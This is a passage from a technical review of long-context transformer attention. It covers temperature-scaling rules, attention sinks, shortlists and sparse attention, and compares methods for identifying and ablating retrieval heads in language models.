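Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that the multiplier should grow logarithmically in a simplified model where all pairs of tokens are equally similar. If it grows more slowly, all the tokens' states collapse towards one direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself.

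Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the answer depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest. Let C(t) be the number of tokens within t points of the top score. The multiplier should grow in step with

Λ = the largest value of ln C(t) / t over all gaps t > 0

When every distractor is the same distance below the top score, Λ is ln n divided by that distance, which gives the logarithmic rule. The multiplier must grow faster than this if the nearest competitors get closer as the text grows, and can grow more slowly if they become relatively rare. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) covers the case where keys fall at random around the query. As the text grows, more keys land very near the query, so the multiplier has to grow as a power of the length.

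Hayase and Karakida tested their rule by using (ln n)^ξ as the multiplier and varying ξ. Qwen-7B-Chat, trained on texts of 8,192 tokens and tested at 16,384 and 32,768, predicted best with ξ between 2 and 2.5. In a 124-million-parameter GPT model that learned its own multipliers, ξ was between 0.4 and 0.5. Λ, computed from the attention scores alone, correctly predicted which model needed more than the plain logarithm (ξ = 1) and which needed less. The practical differences are modest at these lengths, since at 32,768 tokens ξ = 1 multiplies Qwen's scores by 1.15 and ξ = 2 by 1.33. Heads within one model also differ, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single multiplier can't be right for all of them.

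### Scaling, sinks and shortlists on the same task

Gollapudi and colleagues compared three remedies in BlockSearch. The first multiplied scores by the logarithm of the number of documents. The second added a learned sink to the softmax denominator, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The third ranked the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and kept only the top 256 visible from layer 17 onwards.

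The table gives accuracy with the largest collections, which have 10,000 documents. In LIMIT, the third test, the documents list what invented people like, and a typical query is "Who likes Joshua Trees?" The figures are rounded because the paper's text and tables differ by a point or two in a few places.

| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned sink | 3% | 1% | 0% |
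| Scores × log N | 17% | 57% | 1% |
| Shortlist of 256 | 19% | 79% | – |
| Scaling and shortlist | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Dense retriever | 20% | 80% | 3% |

The sink failed because it shrinks every document's weight by the same factor, so the answer document gains no weight relative to the others. This made the head's output smaller, but the content of that output also had to change.

Scaling worked much better, but the answer document still got only 1.9% of the attention weight on MS MARCO, almost exactly what the unmodified model gave it with 5,000 documents. Accuracy was also similar, at about 17% against 18.8%. Across the unmodified, sink and scaled versions, similar weights go with similar accuracy, even when the collections differ in size. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the weight on the answer document matters more than the number of documents itself.

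The shortlist is the best evidence that dilution causes errors. It changed only which documents the later layers could attend to, with no further training. On MS MARCO, the answer document made the shortlist for 96% of queries. The other 255 documents were those the model scored as most similar to the query, so the shortlist removed weak distractors and kept strong ones. Accuracy on HotpotQA still rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. Thousands of individually weak distractors had evidently caused most of the errors, as the dilution formula predicts. However, each training prompt also contained 256 documents, so the shortlist may have helped partly by returning the later layers to the number of documents they were trained on.

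On LIMIT, the combined method beat the dense retriever at every size, but its score still fell from 50% with 46 documents to 14% with 10,000. It also needs far more memory. The key-value cache for 10,000 MS MARCO documents takes about 101 GiB, compared with 20 MB for the dense retriever's vectors.

### Weights of exactly zero

Scaling and shortlists both keep the softmax, which gives every visible token some weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced it with α-entmax, a function that can give a token no weight at all:

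weightⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)·scoreⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is set so that the weights sum to one. Any token whose scaled score is below τ gets a weight of exactly zero, so adding another such token doesn't change the other weights. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax, and larger values of α make the weights sparser.

With α = 2, a token that scores at least one point above all others receives the entire weight, whatever the length of the text. The gap of 8 in the earlier example is well above this threshold. A token that leads by only half a point still gets at least half of the weight over any number of equal distractors, while under softmax its weight would approach zero as distractors were added.

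Sparse attention can also discard too much. If distractor scores vary at random, the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens as the text grows, roughly in proportion to √(ln n) for n tokens. A fixed threshold then cuts off more and more tokens, including some relevant ones. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to scale its scores up or down with length. In a 120-million-parameter language model, the heads learned clearly different curves, many of which did not fit a plain logarithm.

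After training on sequences of 64 tokens, a model with this adaptive version recalled 95.3% of the requested associations at 65,000 tokens, about 1,000 times the training length. This was a synthetic task with a clear-cut right answer, and part of the result came from a different position scheme, which combines attention that has no position encoding with attention that penalises distance. That scheme helped every method compared. The gains were smaller in ordinary language modelling, where retrieval improved at eight times the training length.

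### Adjusting the queries to the text

Bansal and colleagues tried to widen the gap for each particular text without changing the softmax. They first confirmed that length alone hurts performance by asking Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find a planted fault, either a one-line bug in a code repository or one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. Accuracy dropped sharply as the surrounding material grew, even though the fault stayed the same. Letting the models reason in writing before answering helped with short inputs, but the benefit nearly disappeared with long ones.

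A proof for a single layer explains why more reasoning may not help. When the model generates a new token, a head's output contains information from the evidence only in proportion to the weight the head gives it. If every reasoning step gives the evidence a tiny weight, the reasoning can't recover it. The proof no longer applies once any step attends to the evidence properly.

One method briefly trains the model on the text it has been given. The model reads the text once and stores its keys and values. It then takes 32 training steps on random stretches of 128 tokens, predicting each next token and changing only the matrices that produce queries. Because the keys and values don't change, the stored cache remains valid. For Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and by 14.1 on parts of ZeroScrolls, two collections of long-document tasks. It beat having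 the model write out its reasoning with the same amount of computation. The attention weight on the evidence also fell much less as the synthetic inputs grew.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Bansal and colleagues prove that a training step widens the gap if its goal is to increase the weight on the evidence. But the actual steps only train the model to predict random parts of the text, without identifying the evidence. This training may adapt the queries to the text in other useful ways.

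The finding about written reasoning may not extend to the strongest models either. GPT-6 Astra's high MRCR score near a million tokens suggests that its heads keep a wide enough gap at that length, or that its reasoning makes up for a narrow one.

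## Heads that copy facts from far back

Most of a model's attention heads rarely fetch anything from distant text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that a few per cent of heads do most of the retrieval in needle tests, and called them retrieval heads. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied position bias.) The paper first appeared in April 2024, and much of the later research on these heads uses its method or tries to improve on it.

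### Scoring a head by what it copies

Wu and colleagues run a needle test and check, for every token the model writes, where each head puts its largest attention weight. A head copies a token if that largest weight falls inside the needle, on the same token that the model is writing. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of those that the head copies, then

retrieval score = |g| / |k|

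Suppose the needle is "The ferry to Orsa leaves at 6:40." and the model splits it into ten tokens: The, ferry, to, Orsa, leaves, at, 6, the colon, 40 and the full stop. When the model is asked about the ferry, it repeats the whole sentence.

- Head A attends mostly to the first token of the document while the model writes "The", and then to the right needle token for each of the other nine. It scores 0.9.
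- Head B attends mostly to the right token only for "6", the colon and "40". It scores 0.3.
- Head C always gives 40% of its weight to the right token, but 45% to the attention sink. It scores 0.

The score is strict enough that a head can attend to the needle at every step and still score zero, as head C does. The score also depends on what the model writes. If the model had replied only "6:40", no head could have scored above 0.3.

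Wu and colleagues used three needles to find the retrieval heads in a model, each with its own question and unrelated text. They tested each needle at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and at 10 positions per length, for a total of 600 tests per model. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer from memory. The ranking of heads fluctuated at first but soon settled, and in Mistral 7B, 100 needles gave the same result as 10.

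A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score exceeds 0.1. Wu and colleagues describe this as copying in at least 10% of the tests, but that is only one way to reach the threshold. A head that copies the whole needle in 60 of the 600 tests averages 0.1, and so does a head that copies a tenth of the needle's tokens in every test. A second measure, activation frequency, is the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It would be 10% for the first head and 100% for the second.

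### A small set that related models share

Wu and colleagues tested models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5) and found that the scores had a similar distribution in all of them.

| Average retrieval score | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45–73% |
| Between 0 and 0.1 | 25–52% |
| Above 0.1 | 3–6% |
| Above 0.5 (included in the row above) | 0.1–0.8% |

A model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-2-7B, would have roughly 30 to 60 retrieval heads, and at most eight of them would copy more than half of the needle on average.

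Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on long texts, copied at least one token in every context tested. Yi-6B-200K had 36 such heads. Other heads copied only some kinds of content. When the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, for example, some copied only the words about the sandwich and others only the name of the park. The tests covered many context lengths and needle positions but only three needles, so a head that was active every time might still fail to copy other kinds of facts.

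Related models largely use the same heads. Retrieval scores had a correlation of 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its 80K version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model probably built from it. The original Llama-2-7B was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the extra training on long texts seems to have mostly reused heads that already copied from context.

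The correlations across model families were all between −0.03 and 0.05. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but we can conclude little from these figures because they compare heads with the same layer and number in two models, and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Two separately trained models could have equivalent retrieval heads under different numbers and still show a correlation near zero.

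### Disabling the heads

Wu and colleagues wrote new needle tests to measure the effect of disabling heads. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6% with its top 20 retrieval heads disabled, compared with 94.7% with 20 random heads disabled. All three models tested scored below 50% with 50 retrieval heads disabled, about 5% of the total, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Disabling retrieval heads also did more damage than disabling random ones in Jamba, which combines attention with layers that keep only a fixed-size state.

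They then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on four other tasks: GSM8K, MMLU, MuSiQue (questions that require several facts) and a set of questions about recent news articles that the model could not have seen in training. The model answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). The table gives accuracy in per cent for GSM8K and MMLU, and F1 scores for the news questions and MuSiQue.

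| Task | None disabled | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, with reasoning | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K, direct | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
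| MMLU, direct | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, direct | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 12.5 |

The clearest result comes from the news questions, where disabling random heads made almost no difference but disabling retrieval heads lowered the score by about 8 points and then 23. This is good evidence that retrieval heads matter for real documents as well as planted sentences.

The columns for 100 heads need caution because, by the 0.1 threshold, a model of this size has at most about 60 retrieval heads, so at least 40 of the 100 don't meet the definition. Wu and colleagues also say that disabling retrieval heads makes a model's answers false but leaves them fluent. That fits their needle example, in which the model suggested going to the beach, but not all of their examples with 100 heads disabled. Disabling that many heads caused damage well beyond retrieval. When asked to paraphrase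 a sentence about a legendary forest, the model wrote that "murmurous shapes say colossal tales".

### Looking back while reasoning

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends heavily on retrieval heads, because each step has to refer back to the question or earlier steps. They think direct answers come mainly from what the model memorised in training.

The GSM8K scores partly support this. Accuracy fell by 23 points with 50 retrieval heads disabled, but it also fell by 11 with 50 random heads disabled. Roughly half of the loss may therefore come from disabling any 50 heads. The direct answers make a poor comparison because the intact model got only 2.5% of them right, so its accuracy could barely fall.

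MMLU is a better test of the contrast between direct answers and answers with reasoning. Disabling retrieval heads barely changed accuracy on direct answers, but accuracy with reasoning fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. On MuSiQue, however, reasoning gave a lower score than direct answers even in the intact model, and disabling retrieval heads lowered the score by only about two points.

The worked examples are also less clear than they look. In one, the model had to add up the cost of three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes. With 100 retrieval heads disabled, it left out the shoes, which suggests it failed to look back at the question. But it also made an arithmetic mistake, writing that 3 × 16.5 is 59.10.

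GSM8K problems are short, so these results concern looking back a few sentences. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning over longer texts. The researchers scattered records of cities and scores through texts of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count the records. When the models answered without reasoning, some heads spread their attention over many records at once. When the models reasoned, they listed the records one by one, and just before each item certain heads attended mainly to the next record.

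Shan and colleagues picked these heads by the attention weight they gave to the next record, without requiring them to copy it. They disabled 128 such heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma, starting partway through the list. Failures on the next item rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points for random heads from the same layers. Failures on the final count rose by 100 points in both models, but this measure is less specific because disabling random heads also raised them by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma.

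The heads seem to matter mainly while the model is writing the list. When Shan and colleagues erased the model's internal states at the original records after the list was complete, accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Erasing the states at the list instead lowered it to 1% and 15%. Reasoning thus replaced one difficult reading of many records with a series of single lookups, and the model could then read the results from its own text.

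Reasoning raised counting accuracy by 28 to 63 points on average, depending on the model, but errors still add up. If each lookup fails independently with probability γ, the chance of getting all N right is

(1 − γ)^N

A model that fails on 2% of records would list all 20 records correctly only 67% of the time. If the failure rate rises with the length of the text, accuracy falls most on long lists.

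### Three kinds of wrong answer

Wu and colleagues sorted the errors in their needle tests into three kinds and looked at what the retrieval heads attended to in each. Their example needle is about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

In incomplete retrieval, the model recommended going to the park but left out the sandwich, and the retrieval heads had missed the words about it. In wrong extraction, the heads were active but attended to an irrelevant sentence. This error also occurred with no heads disabled. In hallucination, the model invented an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, and the heads attended mostly to the first token.

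As Wu and colleagues disabled more heads, incomplete answers appeared first, typically once the heads with scores above 0.4 were disabled. Invented answers became common later. This order makes sense if different heads copy different parts of the needle, because the weaker heads can still copy some of it after the strongest are disabled.

Wu and colleagues also report that when a model invents an answer, its retrieval heads are inactive or only partly active. This is partly true by definition, because a head can copy a needle token only when the model writes one. Their observation that the heads attend to the first token instead is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the retrieval score. It fits the threshold account of sinks, in which a head attends to the first token when no other token scores high enough.

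That does not establish the cause. Earlier layers may have produced a poor query, or too many other tokens may have competed with the needle for attention. In either case, the retrieval head would be working normally on bad input.

### Necessary, but not shown to be sufficient

The ablations show that these models need their retrieval heads to pass needle tests. The heads aren't enough on their own, because earlier layers must supply a useful query and later layers must use what the heads retrieve. The ablations also don't show that failing retrieval heads cause an intact model's errors, because an intact model may have a different reason for giving the same wrong answer as a model with 50 heads removed.

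Zhao, Yin and Durrett came closer to testing whether retrieval heads are sufficient in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024). They extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training separate copies on real questions and on various kinds of artificial data. The more closely a copy's retrieval scores matched those of the copy trained on real data, the better it usually did on the real task. But some copies had much the same retrieval heads and still did worse.

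Zhao and colleagues then transplanted the activity of the shared heads from the copy trained on real data into the other copies. One of these had learned only to look up entries in artificial dictionaries. Transplanting the activity of 71 heads raised its F1 score on questions about a set of documents from 0.48 to 0.73, which closed about three-quarters of the gap to the 0.82 scored by the copy trained on real data. Transplanting the same number of random heads gave 0.50.

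The same procedure helped much less with questions that required three connected facts. The score of the copy trained on artificial dictionaries rose from 0.32 to 0.36, while transplanting random heads gave 0.35. In three other copies, the transplant lowered the score. Even the large gain doesn't show that the heads are enough on their own, because their activity came from a model whose earlier layers had also learned from real data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that after artificial training, the heads may receive unsuitable input when the model processes real text.

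To explain ordinary errors, researchers would need to test a single intact model. They could take a run in which it produces a made-up answer, replace the retrieval heads' activity with that from a run in which it retrieves the same needle, and see whether the answer changes. If it did, the missing information would have been in those heads' output; otherwise, the cause would probably lie elsewhere.

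### How they differ from induction heads

Retrieval heads and induction heads both copy from earlier text. Wu and colleagues defend the distinction between them partly by noting that they studied larger models and different tasks than Olsson and colleagues did, but these differences between the studies don't establish that the heads differ.

Induction heads and retrieval heads differ more clearly in how they find the right place in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what came next. A retrieval head has to find the information that answers the question, even if the words just before the answer are new or occur throughout the text. For example, if the model has just written "at" and needs to give a departure time, the text may contain hundreds of earlier uses of "at" followed by something else.

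The retrieval score doesn't separate the two well. Once the model has started to repeat the ferry sentence, each further token continues a repeated pattern. An induction head that matched several preceding words could copy nine of the ten tokens without using the question, and it would score as high as Head A. Only the start of the answer clearly requires more than continuing a pattern.

The counting task of Shan and colleagues is a better example of retrieval without simple induction. Unrelated filler follows each record in the text, so a head that continued from the last item would read the filler. The model has to skip this filler to list the next record.

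The two kinds of head are about equally rare in some models. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3. We can't tell from how rare they are whether they are the same heads.

A head's layer is also an unreliable guide to whether it is a retrieval head or an induction head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) places induction heads in the early to middle layers of the Pythia models, and Olsson and colleagues found most of them in the first half of their larger models. Some of the strongest retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K are in an overlapping range, layers 6 to 19 of 32.

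### What newer models confirm

Later studies have also found that few heads retrieve strongly. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports this for two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for programming and one for reasoning. The heads' retrieval scores had largely the same pattern in both versions, which supports the claim that related models share their retrieval heads. In these models, the strong heads were concentrated in later layers.

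Disabling retrieval heads has the same effect in newer models too. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) classed 4 to 9% of heads in four models as retrieval heads. Disabling them reduced needle-in-a-haystack accuracy from 100% to zero in OLMo-2 and to 58% in Qwen2.5, while disabling random heads had no effect.

The share of heads that count as retrieval heads is less certain because it depends on the score threshold. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used Wu and colleagues' program and kept the threshold of 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. They found that retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in some models than in others. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) requires a score of at least 0.5, while Zhao and colleagues count every head with a score above zero,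 which gave 129 retrieval heads in one of their Llama-3-8B copies.

Some newer results suggest that the copy score misses important heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) reports that disabling the 32 heads with the highest copy scores in Llama-3.1-8B did much less damage on a needle test than disabling 32 heads chosen by another method. Gema and colleagues found that when the answer was not a literal copy, Qwen3-8B kept most of its score (0.29, down from 0.40) with the top 50 copying heads disabled. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues found that different heads do the copying from one token to the next, which an average score does not show.

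Several newer studies looked for these heads only in fairly short texts. Ma and Okazaki used lengths up to 5,000 tokens, which they say Wu and colleagues recommend, and *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* used the same limit to save memory. Their rankings come from texts at most a tenth as long as the longest in the original detection runs.

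## Competing ways to identify retrieval heads

A model can use a fact from a long text without copying it. Suppose the ferry document gives a departure time of 6:40, and a user asks whether they can catch the ferry after breakfast at seven. If the model correctly answers "No", some head probably retrieved the time, but every head gets a copy score of zero because the score counts only the times when a head attends to the same token that the model is writing.

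NoLiMa's questions cause the same problem. Gema and colleagues applied the copy score to them, keeping only runs in which the model got most of the answer right. The highest-scoring head still averaged 0.03, compared with 0.97 on a literal needle test. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures, which often identify different heads in the same model.

### Attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure how much attention weight a head gives to the relevant passages while the model reads the question:

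QRscore = (1/|q|) Σₜ Σⱼ weightₜⱼ

Here t runs over the |q| tokens of the question, and j over all tokens in the relevant passages. If a head gives the ferry sentence 40% of its weight at half of the question's tokens and none at the other half, its QRscore is 0.2. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so the score doesn't depend on whether the answer is a copy, a paraphrase or a "No".

Zhang and colleagues average this score over a set of examples and call the top-scoring heads query-focused retrieval heads (QRHead, or QR heads). They also replace the needle test with more natural data, including a set of 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about a user's past chats with an assistant. The method requires labels for which passages are relevant, but not the answers to the questions.

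Disabling the top 32 QR heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the model fail a needle test almost completely. Disabling the 32 heads with the highest copy scores had a much smaller effect, even though those heads had been chosen using a needle test and the QR heads had not. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 16 QR heads also had a larger effect than disabling the 16 heads with the highest copy scores, but the difference was smaller when 32 were disabled.

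QR heads can also be used for search. The model reads the question and all the passages, which are then ranked by the attention they receive from 16 chosen heads. The table shows recall on LongMemEval (the percentage of relevant passages ranked near the top) and ranking quality (from 0 to 100) on BEIR, a collection of search tasks.

| Heads used | Llama, LongMemEval | Qwen, LongMemEval | Llama, BEIR | Qwen, BEIR |
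|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 | 42.8 | 22.6 |
| Copy score, needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| QRscore, needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| QRscore, LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 | 47.1 | 32.1 |

The last three rows show that the new score improved the results more than the new data did in three of the four columns. However, the ablation is a fairer test than this comparison, which favours QR heads because it ranks passages by the same quantity that QRscore measures. Copying heads act while the model writes an answer, and in this comparison the model writes nothing.

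Giving the model only the top-ranked passages can improve its answers, but doesn't always do so. On CLIPPER, which asks whether claims about a book are true, the QR heads of Llama-3.2-3B put 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five, close to the 98.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. With those chapters, the large model got 74.1% of the answers right. The small model got only 24.4% right, about the same as with the whole book, so finding the chapters was evidently not its main difficulty.

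### From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether heads chosen on shorter texts remain useful on longer ones, varying the length by changing the number of documents. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two BEIR search tasks and on LongMemEval.

| Heads used | Search, 32K | Search, 128K | LongMemEval, 32K | LongMemEval, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 66.7 | 56.5 | 85.2 | 78.2 |
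| QR heads chosen at 32K | 70.1 | 63.9 | 89.2 | 85.2 |
| QR heads chosen at 128K | 68.8 | 67.2 | 89.2 | 85.6 |

The length at which the heads were chosen made almost no difference on LongMemEval. On the search tasks at 128,000 tokens, the heads chosen at 32,000 kept about 70% of the others' advantage over using all heads. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

This is good evidence that a ranking made on shorter texts is still useful at four times the length. However, the score of the heads chosen at 32,000 tokens fell by six points on the search tasks, so the heads might not work as well at the longer length. Zhang and colleagues compared only how well the heads on each list rank passages, so the two lists may contain different heads.

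### Telling the right passage from similar ones

A head can give the right passage a lot of attention and a wrong one even more. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, object that QRscore ignores this. Their own score compares the attention a₊ on the right document with the attention aᵢ on each wrong one:

score = exp(a₊/t) / (exp(a₊/t) + Σᵢ exp(aᵢ/t))

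The temperature t sets how sharply the score separates the documents. With two documents and t = 0.1, the value used for Llama, a head that gives 20% of its weight to the right document and 30% to the wrong one scores 0.27. A head that gives them 5% and 1% scores 0.60. QRscore would rank the first head higher, although the second is better at distinguishing the right document from the wrong one.

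Tran and colleagues chose their contrastive heads using 1,000 questions, each with one right passage and 49 similar wrong ones, and kept the top eight. The advantage of these heads was clearest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many near-duplicates. With Llama-3.1-8B, contrastive heads scored 82.3 on Quora, while QR heads scored 74.6, worse than using all heads (78.7). Over all 15 BEIR datasets the differences were small: 50.0 for copy heads, 50.2 for all heads, 51.3 for QR heads and 52.1 for contrastive heads.

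These results show which heads' attention best lets an observer identify the relevant document, but the model may not rely on those heads.

### What a head writes towards the answer

All of these scores use only attention weights. Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), the method of Gema and colleagues, also takes into account what the head writes. It multiplies the attention weight on each token by how far the vector written from that token pushes the model towards the right answer:

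contribution of token j = weightⱼ × (u · W_O vⱼ)

In the Eiffel Tower example, the head with 30% of its weight on the landmark ranks first by attention. LOCOS ranks the other head first because that head adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki", although its weight is only 8%.

A head might also push towards "Yuki" whatever it reads, perhaps because the name is common. To remove such effects, Gema and colleagues subtract what an equally long stretch of other text contributes on average:

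score = Σ(needle) contributionⱼ − n/(N − n) × Σ(elsewhere) contributionⱼ

The needle has n tokens and the whole text has N. In an example with invented numbers, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text adds 4.7 to the logit. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 minus 0.23, or about 4.5. The final score is the average of these scores over all correct answer tokens the model writes.

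Because the comparison is per token, the head in the illustration gets a high score even though the rest of the text, in total, pushes towards the answer 12 times as much as the needle does.

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the chosen heads with average ones, so that the heads no longer responded to the content of the question. They then measured ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequences of the model's answer and the correct answer, on 800 new NoLiMa questions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled.

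| How the heads were ranked | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention only, needle minus elsewhere | – | 0.148 |
| Copy score, literal needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the score to nearly zero in four of the five other models, and to about 0.1 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B.

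The second row applies the LOCOS formula to attention weights instead of contributions. In Qwen3-8B, it accounts for about half of the difference between LOCOS and the copy score from the literal test. So about half of the improvement comes from dropping the requirement that tokens match and comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and the remainder comes from measuring what heads write.

That remainder varies between models. LOCOS was clearly better than the attention-only version in three of the six models and about equal in two. In Gemma-3-27B, LOCOS was worse. Disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 heads chosen by LOCOS. LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it can misjudge heads whose output later layers transform. A learned correction for later layers closed much of the gap when many heads were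 disabled, but it made the choice of the first few heads worse, so the reversal remains largely unexplained.

### Circularity and general damage

One objection to the ablation is that LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so disabling them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that also strongly raise the answer's logit, but from text outside the needle. Disabling these heads did no more damage than disabling random ones.

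This control is weaker than it sounds. A head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and makes the right answer less likely, and disabling such a head should help the model. If the bottom 50 include many heads of this kind, the fact that removing them does no harm is weak evidence about circularity.

The check for general damage is more convincing. With the LOCOS heads disabled, the models did about as well as before at naming the country a city belongs to, answering popular trivia questions and doing simple sums. They could still answer from memory, so disabling the heads had not simply broken them.

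Disabling LOCOS heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that Gema and colleagues had not used to choose the heads. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 of them reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model must follow an object as people carry it from room to room. Across six models and the same two tasks, however, disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12 cases. On MuSiQue, disabling copy heads did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, perhaps because questions that combine several facts also require some literal copying.

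Gema and colleagues ranked the heads on texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and it is unknown whether the ranking holds at 100,000. Attention weight is a factor in every contribution, so dilution could lower a head's score in a longer text even if the head would write the same thing on reading the needle.

### Ranking heads by their effect

Patching tests which heads matter by changing their activity, so researchers don't have to guess from attention or logits. Gema and colleagues did this in two models, copying one head's activity at a time from a prompt with the needle into a version with the needle removed or scrambled. Of the ten heads with the largest effects in each model, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also among the top ten by LOCOS.

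Neither list is simply wrong, since patching one head at a time can miss heads that work as a group or have backups, while LOCOS can miss heads that act through later layers. Gema and colleagues conclude that their top heads matter collectively, and that a head's place on the list doesn't prove it matters by itself. Patching every head also takes roughly 100 times as much computation, so they did it for only two models.

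*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that makes no use of attention weights. After an initial screening, the top 50 heads go through three tests:

- Necessity: removing the head's output makes the right answer less likely.
- Sufficiency: inserting that output into a run with the same context but a different question makes the original answer more likely, although nothing in the new question asks for it.
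- Selectivity: removing the head hurts the retrieval task more than it hurts three matched control tasks.

A further step is to measure each head's effect with the previously selected heads suppressed. This can reveal a backup head that seems unimportant while the others are working.

### Reading and writing in the same head

Research on models that process images suggests that neither reading nor writing is enough. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models several images and a question about one of them. A head counted as a pointer if it gave the right image the most attention. To find writers, the paper trained a small search model on each head's output and tested whether it could identify the right image from that output alone.

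In each model, a single pointer picked the right image out of ten in 79 to 84% of cases, compared with 57% for CLIP, a widely used image search model. But only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointers were also among the top 100 writers.

Park and colleagues then disabled up to 30 heads at a time while the model read the question. Disabling heads on both lists hurt performance most consistently. Disabling pointer-only heads had a modest effect, and disabling writer-only heads had hardly more effect than disabling random ones. A head's output can thus contain the right information without the model using it. However, the heads on both lists may just be the strongest of each kind, which would explain part of the result.

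The timing of the measurement matters too. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), which also studied image models, reports that removing heads does more damage when they are chosen by their attention while the model writes its answer than while it reads the question. QRscore measures attention while the model reads the question, yet it outperforms the copy score. This doesn't contradict the paper's finding, because the copy score also requires matching tokens, but it leaves open whether the question is the best place to measure.

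### How far the lists agree

The table compares lists of equal length from the same model. The last column gives the number of heads that two random lists would share on average.

| Model | Measures compared | Length of each list | Heads in common | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy score and QRscore | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy score and QRscore | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy score and contrastive score | 8 | 0 | under 1 |
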